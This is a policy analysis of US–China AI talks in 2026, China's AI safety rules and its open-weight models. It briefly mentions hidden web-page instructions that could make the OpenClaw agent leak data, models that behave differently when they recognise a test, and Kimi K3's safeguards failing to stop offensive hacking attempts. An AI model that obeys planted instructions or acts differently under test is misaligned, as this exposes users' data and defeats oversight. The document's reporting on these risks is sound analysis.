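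A channel can still be useful without definitions. Washington and Moscow set up their 1963 hotline for emergencies, and the leaders judged for themselves what counted as one. A similar AI channel could help in a crisis that both governments already knew about, for instance by letting one explain that an attack was an accident. It would do much less to reveal accidents that a government had kept secret. The channel would also need people to answer it. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

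### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

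The exchange on testing would bring the talks closer to AI safety in the usual English sense. It should be possible between rivals because a government can describe how it tests models without sharing the results. It carries some risk, since a good test for hacking ability also reveals what the tester knows about hacking. Exchanging methods also doesn't oblige anyone to use them, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

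Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI, and for AI to always remain under human control. He used the phrase "mutual benefit" about trade, not AI. The word "safety" may translate *ānquán*, which can also mean "security". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) has "safety" in its headline and "security risks" in its summary.

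Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He counted this among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

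These are three different rules. "Any military decisions" would cover a ship's defence system that has seconds to shoot down a missile. A rule about launching major operations would not cover such systems, and it would let drones choose their own targets once a human had approved an attack. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike or only that someone supervises and can intervene. The agreement would go well beyond Lima on the broadest reading, but on the narrowest it would rule out something few commanders would want to do anyway.

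Xinhua's account contains no military agreement. The account's brevity does not fully explain the omission, because Xinhua did report another agreement from the same meeting, to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Perhaps Xi made a general remark about human control and Bessent gave it a military meaning. Or the leaders may have agreed on what Bessent described, and Beijing preferred not to publicise a limit on its armed forces. Until China confirms the agreement, it is safest to describe it as a shared view reported by the American side, with no published text. By contrast, both governments are on record about nuclear weapons.

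It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, but neither his remarks afterwards nor Xinhua's account mentions a separate session, a definition of an incident or a working channel. The leaders' conversation might count as the promised "exchange", since neither government had specified who would take part. However, it is very unlikely to have addressed all the questions on Yuyuan Tantian's list in an hour that also had to cover trade and Taiwan.

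Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will be a pressing issue there, because the two sides have tariff cuts to finalise and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Two countries or the whole world?

China and the United States also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed diplomacy on superintelligence but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology.

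The United States can consistently reject global rules on AI and still want a direct channel to Beijing. The two governments can warn each other about accidents without giving an international body authority over American companies, and the September agreement creates no such body.

China's foreign ministry describes the same dialogue differently. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to keep talking with the United States, and in the same answer stressed the UN's central role in a fair system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service (2026). Yuyuan Tantian argued that more countries should be heard because society as a whole would bear the consequences of dangerous models and deepfakes. The argument has some force for countries that host neither the leading developers nor the talks, since an accident could affect them too and a two-country channel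 does not guarantee them any warning. But including them would make it harder to exchange sensitive information and would take the dialogue in the direction Kratsios ruled out.

### Chips and distillation

The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new controls also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, so companies in third countries could lose business. In the same period, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When a reporter asked about that agreement on 16 November, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed "closed, exclusive circles" (China News Service, 2026). She did not threaten to call off the summit or the AI talks.

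Chinese officials and state media treat such restrictions as zero-sum conduct. In May Wang Yi asked each country to respect the other's "right to development", and the July People's Daily commentary linked technological blockades directly to zero-sum games. The charge has some merit, because an ordinary chip sale benefits both the American seller and the Chinese buyer. When Washington blocks the sale, it gives up an American gain to deny one to China.

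The American case is that the sale has other consequences. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that US laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. This argument is partly about relative gains, since the United States wants to stay ahead even if both countries would profit from trade. It is also about absolute harm. On this view the sale was never win-win, because chips sold to China could help train models that attackers then use against American hospitals or power companies, which could leave the United States worse off however much Nvidia earned.

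The strength of the security case depends on facts that the slogans leave out. A lead in AI helps with defence if American companies use it to repair weaknesses before attackers find them, but it does not disable Chinese models that attackers have already downloaded. Restrictions may also encourage Chinese companies to build their own chips, which would reduce American leverage later. Bessent thinks Chinese companies are "probably many years behind", an estimate that suits the policy he is defending.

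The United States does still license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip. Bessent said that Chinese orders for it had been few because China was trying to build up its own industry. If he is right, China is also giving up mutually profitable trade for the sake of independence. Its reasons would resemble the American ones, though a Chinese official could fairly answer that the threat of further controls makes it unwise to depend on American chips.

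The dispute over distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, concerns gains that American companies say they never agreed to share. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters later reported that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard, and American developers use it on their own models, but they object to others doing so without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems.

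If the distillation accusation is correct, it complicates China's claim to be supplying a public good. Users in poorer countries may still benefit from free Chinese models, but some of that benefit would come at the expense of American companies that had refused to provide it. The US government also has a reason to overstate the role of distillation, because doing so makes Chinese progress look dependent on American models.

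Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for a rule against machines starting wars, because both countries gain from it and neither has to give up its lead. Competition is harder to keep out of exchanges on testing the most advanced models, or a duty to report their failures, when each government suspects the other will use what it learns to catch up or pull ahead.

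## Does China's conduct on AI safety match the words?

China's conduct on AI safety only partly matches its words. Chinese regulators have written detailed guidance on loss of control and on using AI to make weapons, and in October 2026 two ministries proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code. But China's binding rules mostly concern content, data and consumer protection, and China, like the United States, has accepted no binding international limit on its leading developers. Most of what China has done would also suit a government that cared only about its own security, so it shows little about what China would sacrifice for the security of others.

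### Guidance on extreme risks, law on content

China's fullest statement on AI risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, written by a national standards committee called TC260. The committee issued Version 1.0 in September 2024 to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to its introduction.

The second edition, a year later, has much more on severe harm (Sheehan and Singer 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It warns that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, that terrorists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, leaving final decisions to humans and building "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. For open models, it recommends only better assessment of how security flaws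 spread from one model to the next.

Developers can legally ignore the framework. But its drafters seem to have written it more for Chinese officials and companies than for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer point out that they launched the second edition at a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. A government has less reason to feign concern to its own bureaucracy than to a rival. TC260 also moves quickly from guidance to technical standards. Within four months of the first edition, it had drafted a list of the standards it needed. But those that had taken effect by October 2025 cover the labelling of AI-generated content, not catastrophic risks. A third edition came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Trump in Washington, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI.

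China's binding rules have different priorities. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, all backed by fines and other penalties. They require providers to label synthetic content and avoid discrimination, and help the state control political content online. The government planned a general AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, then postponed it while dealing with the economy. A later revision of the cybersecurity law added provisions on AI but no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

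| Measure | Binding? | Severe misuse or loss of control | Content and social stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI (2021–2023) | Yes | Little | Political content, labelling, discrimination |
| Rule on AI companions (2026) | Yes | Little | Bans AI partners for minors |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | Weapons, malicious use of open models, loss of control | Also covers "information content risks" |
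| Draft technology export controls (2026) | Not yet, but exporters must already register | Ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code | Little |

Chinese officials do not separate these concerns as sharply as the table does, partly because *ānquán* means both safety and security. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that the second edition protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. In March 2026 the authorities raised both kinds of concern about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" warning that the agent could spread misinformation, according to Concordia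 AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Some official circles also give loss of control a lower priority than the framework might suggest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but rated it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

A purely self-interested state would have written most of these rules. The content rules protect the Communist Party's hold on public debate, and as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Still, if China keeps its own systems under control, foreigners are safer too, whatever its reasons. They gain nothing comparable from Chinese censorship, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further, calling key parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards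 of freer societies".

### What developers promise and what tests find

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. China's self-described counterpart, launched in February 2025, is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its Chinese name translates more literally as the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first and drops "research", presumably with foreign readers in mind.

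According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted a session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Hosting the session gave foreign institutes someone to talk to and required little of China. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected the organisation that became WAICO to replace the association as China's main vehicle for safety governance.

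Leading Chinese companies have published less than their American rivals about when they would hold a model back. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed such safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, named twelve developers with published policies. Some were from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none were from China.

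Chinese companies had made some safety commitments by early 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). In 2026 ByteDance created a new safety department and Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A company can do careful work without publishing a policy, but outsiders then cannot tell what result would stop a release, or whether the company ignored such a result.

Safety testing offers mixed evidence. The think tank that played down loss of control also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank is state-affiliated, so publishing this finding was more than advertising. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs another series of safety assessments. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register for them, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations.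 An invitation is weaker than a legal duty because companies with poor models can decline.

Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

### Signatures and science abroad

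China has joined a good deal of international work on civilian AI, most of it at little cost.

| Text or forum | China's part | What it cost China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO declaration on AI (2021) | Signed | Little in practice, though the text opposed mass surveillance |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Little; not legally binding |
| AI summits in Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025) | Took part | Little |
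| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Among the governments that nominated experts | Little; an assessment of evidence, not a set of rules |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | Did not sign; nor did the United States | Signing would have meant endorsing outside tests and shared incident alerts |

A signature can prove little about China's conduct. *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* (Huang, 2023) noted that the UNESCO text China signed called for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned some of China's own uses of AI. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, held in Britain, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). That signature mattered mainly because it brought China into a safety process led by a Western government. China has also issued a joint statement on AI governance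 with France, and *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) counts the later summits among the forums in which China has engaged.

Commitments on military AI would be a stricter test, because they would restrain China's own armed forces. The 2024 understanding with Biden on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. China's official white paper on arms control mentions the danger of combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses but, according to Concordia AI, does not address AI's possible role in biological or nuclear weapons, or in cyberattacks.

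Joint scientific work has produced a shared assessment of the evidence on AI risks, which is more useful than another declaration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has a British secretariat, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors. The report cannot restrain a developer, but it gives officials in rival countries the same evidence to argue about. In July 2026, Concordia AI also brought Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, together with Chinese researchers and a senior UN official at a forum in Shanghai to discuss open models and self-improving AI.

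Unofficial discussions have mostly produced proposals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the Chinese and US governments to name the departments responsible for AI risks and specify which incidents require notice, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan, at a Brookings Institution event in October, suggested that the two countries work together on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not yet a suitable model because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such talks. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

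Slowing AI development would be a far greater sacrifice for China than any of this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a worldwide "pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. The technology analyst Lian Jye Su said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that "China is definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su is not a Chinese official, but the reluctance is easy to understand, because a pause could lock in the American lead and China would have to trust American companies to observe it.

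### Are open models a gift?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. Chinese officials treat such models as their best example of shared benefit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on these models, notes that they are also difficult to make safe, because developers cannot recall them and users can get around their safeguards by training them further.

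Open models have large benefits. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Users can keep their data at home and continue running a model if its maker cuts off service. Chinese developers also argue that security teams can inspect and adapt open models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

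Chinese companies get a lot in return for giving their models away, though it looks like a sacrifice. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, estimates that training a leading model costs about $200 million. Most American companies recover that money by charging for use. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said that open release had made the company famous and helped it win the trust of American customers. He compared the strategy to making a cake bigger before eating any of it.

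The Chinese state also benefits from open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models on their own machines, and it lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models. China would therefore have good reason to support open models even if it had no interest in helping poorer countries. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 to itself when openness conflicted with its commercial interests, though it later returned to open release.

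Misuse complicates the claim that everyone wins. If attackers use a free model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears the loss, although it had no say in the model's release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a joint US–UK government analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The analysis found that the model was well behind the best American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

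Moonshot responded in October by saying it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). This is stronger evidence of commitment than a signed declaration, because the company gave up skills that some customers would want for defence. But Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). If the frontier includes the closed American models, a future Moonshot model could become much better at hacking without breaking that promise.

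Eight days earlier, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry, had proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malicious code and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. A MOFCOM spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that China still supported 互利共赢 ("mutually beneficial, win-win") business and technical cooperation abroad.

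The draft is less strict about open models. It exempts technology that is already public and would give near-automatic approval to companies that want to release AI technology as open source. A ban on exporting malware generators may therefore do little to stop the open release of a general-purpose model that can also write malware. Other technologies on the list, such as chip design, have more to do with China's competitive position than with preventing catastrophe. China has often condemned other governments for restricting technology, and the ministry now defends its own controls as normal international practice.

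Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed that developers register basic open models, submit advanced ones to a security assessment, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. Such a scheme needs a dependable way to tell which models are dangerous, and *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, identifies the lack of one as a central problem. This problem may soon be urgent. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie predicted that by the end of 2026 China would match Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted access to because of its hacking ability.

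### Three readings of China's motives

Ren Xiao, a professor at Fudan University, believes China's stated concern for shared safety is sincere. He argues that Beijing sees zero-sum thinking as harmful and that open models such as DeepSeek's help to prevent a few companies from taking all the gains. The best evidence for his view is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose warnings are addressed to a domestic audience, and Xi's statement to the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that measures against loss of control should improve as AI advances.

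The law fits this reading poorly, since one would expect binding rules on both runaway AI and uncensored chatbots if Beijing feared them equally. A defender of Ren's view can answer that censorship deals with a problem Chinese officials already have, while loss of control is still to come. New rules may also be on the way. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports from November, describes planned safety standards and legislation but gives no timetable. Webster adds that officials may expect advance warning of dangers, because leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones and American companies would probably meet a new danger first. Relying on that warning works only if American accidents become known in China, so Beijing would have a selfish reason to want a working incident channel.

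In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Chinmayi Sharma (2026) sees the same generosity as a way to gain influence. Sharma compares free models to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms and argues that China gives away the weights, sells the services around them and ends up with customers who depend on it. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China similarly describes a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world will use and who will set the rules.

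Some of their best evidence comes from a Chinese scholar, Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, who argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". The draft export controls are also political, since the commerce ministry promises easier technology exports among WAICO members. The complaints about "unilateral coercive measures" in the 2023 initiative suggest that part of China's motive is relief from American chip controls.

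But releasing a model for download gives China little control over its users. They can keep running it without China's permission, and Singapore's switch from Llama to Qwen shows that they can change models. A search for influence also doesn't explain why Moonshot would make its model worse at hacking. Sharma's argument is compatible with both points. Dependence may come from the cloud services, chips and updates around a model, and Chinese networks would be among the targets if attackers got hold of a more dangerous model. Webster suggests that a disaster traced to a Chinese model could also damage China's reputation, much as the Covid-19 pandemic did.

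Sihao Huang and Matt Sheehan fall between these positions. In 2023, Huang thought that China wanted influence and access to chips, but also had real security concerns on which democracies could work with it. Sheehan expects, at best, something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. On this view, China does cooperate on safety when that requires little of it. It will share testing methods, write guidance and join scientific reviews, but it will not slow its developers or let foreigners inspect them.

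The explanation that fits the record best is that China accepts commitments that demand little and refuses those that demand a lot. But it risks explaining everything after the fact, since one can always judge how demanding a commitment is by whether China accepted it. The Paris Call, for example, looked undemanding because it had no deadlines or common limits on risk, yet China stayed out. Beijing may have objected to a small group led by France, since it prefers the UN and its own organisation, or to the promise of outside testing. Either reason is plausible, but neither was obvious in advance.

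The mixed reading is more useful as a prediction. If it is right, Beijing is likely to agree to exchange testing methods with Washington well before it agrees to report its own failures, and to restrict open models once they seriously threaten Chinese networks. It would be evidence against the mixed reading if China offered to let outsiders test its best models before release without getting relief from chip controls in return.
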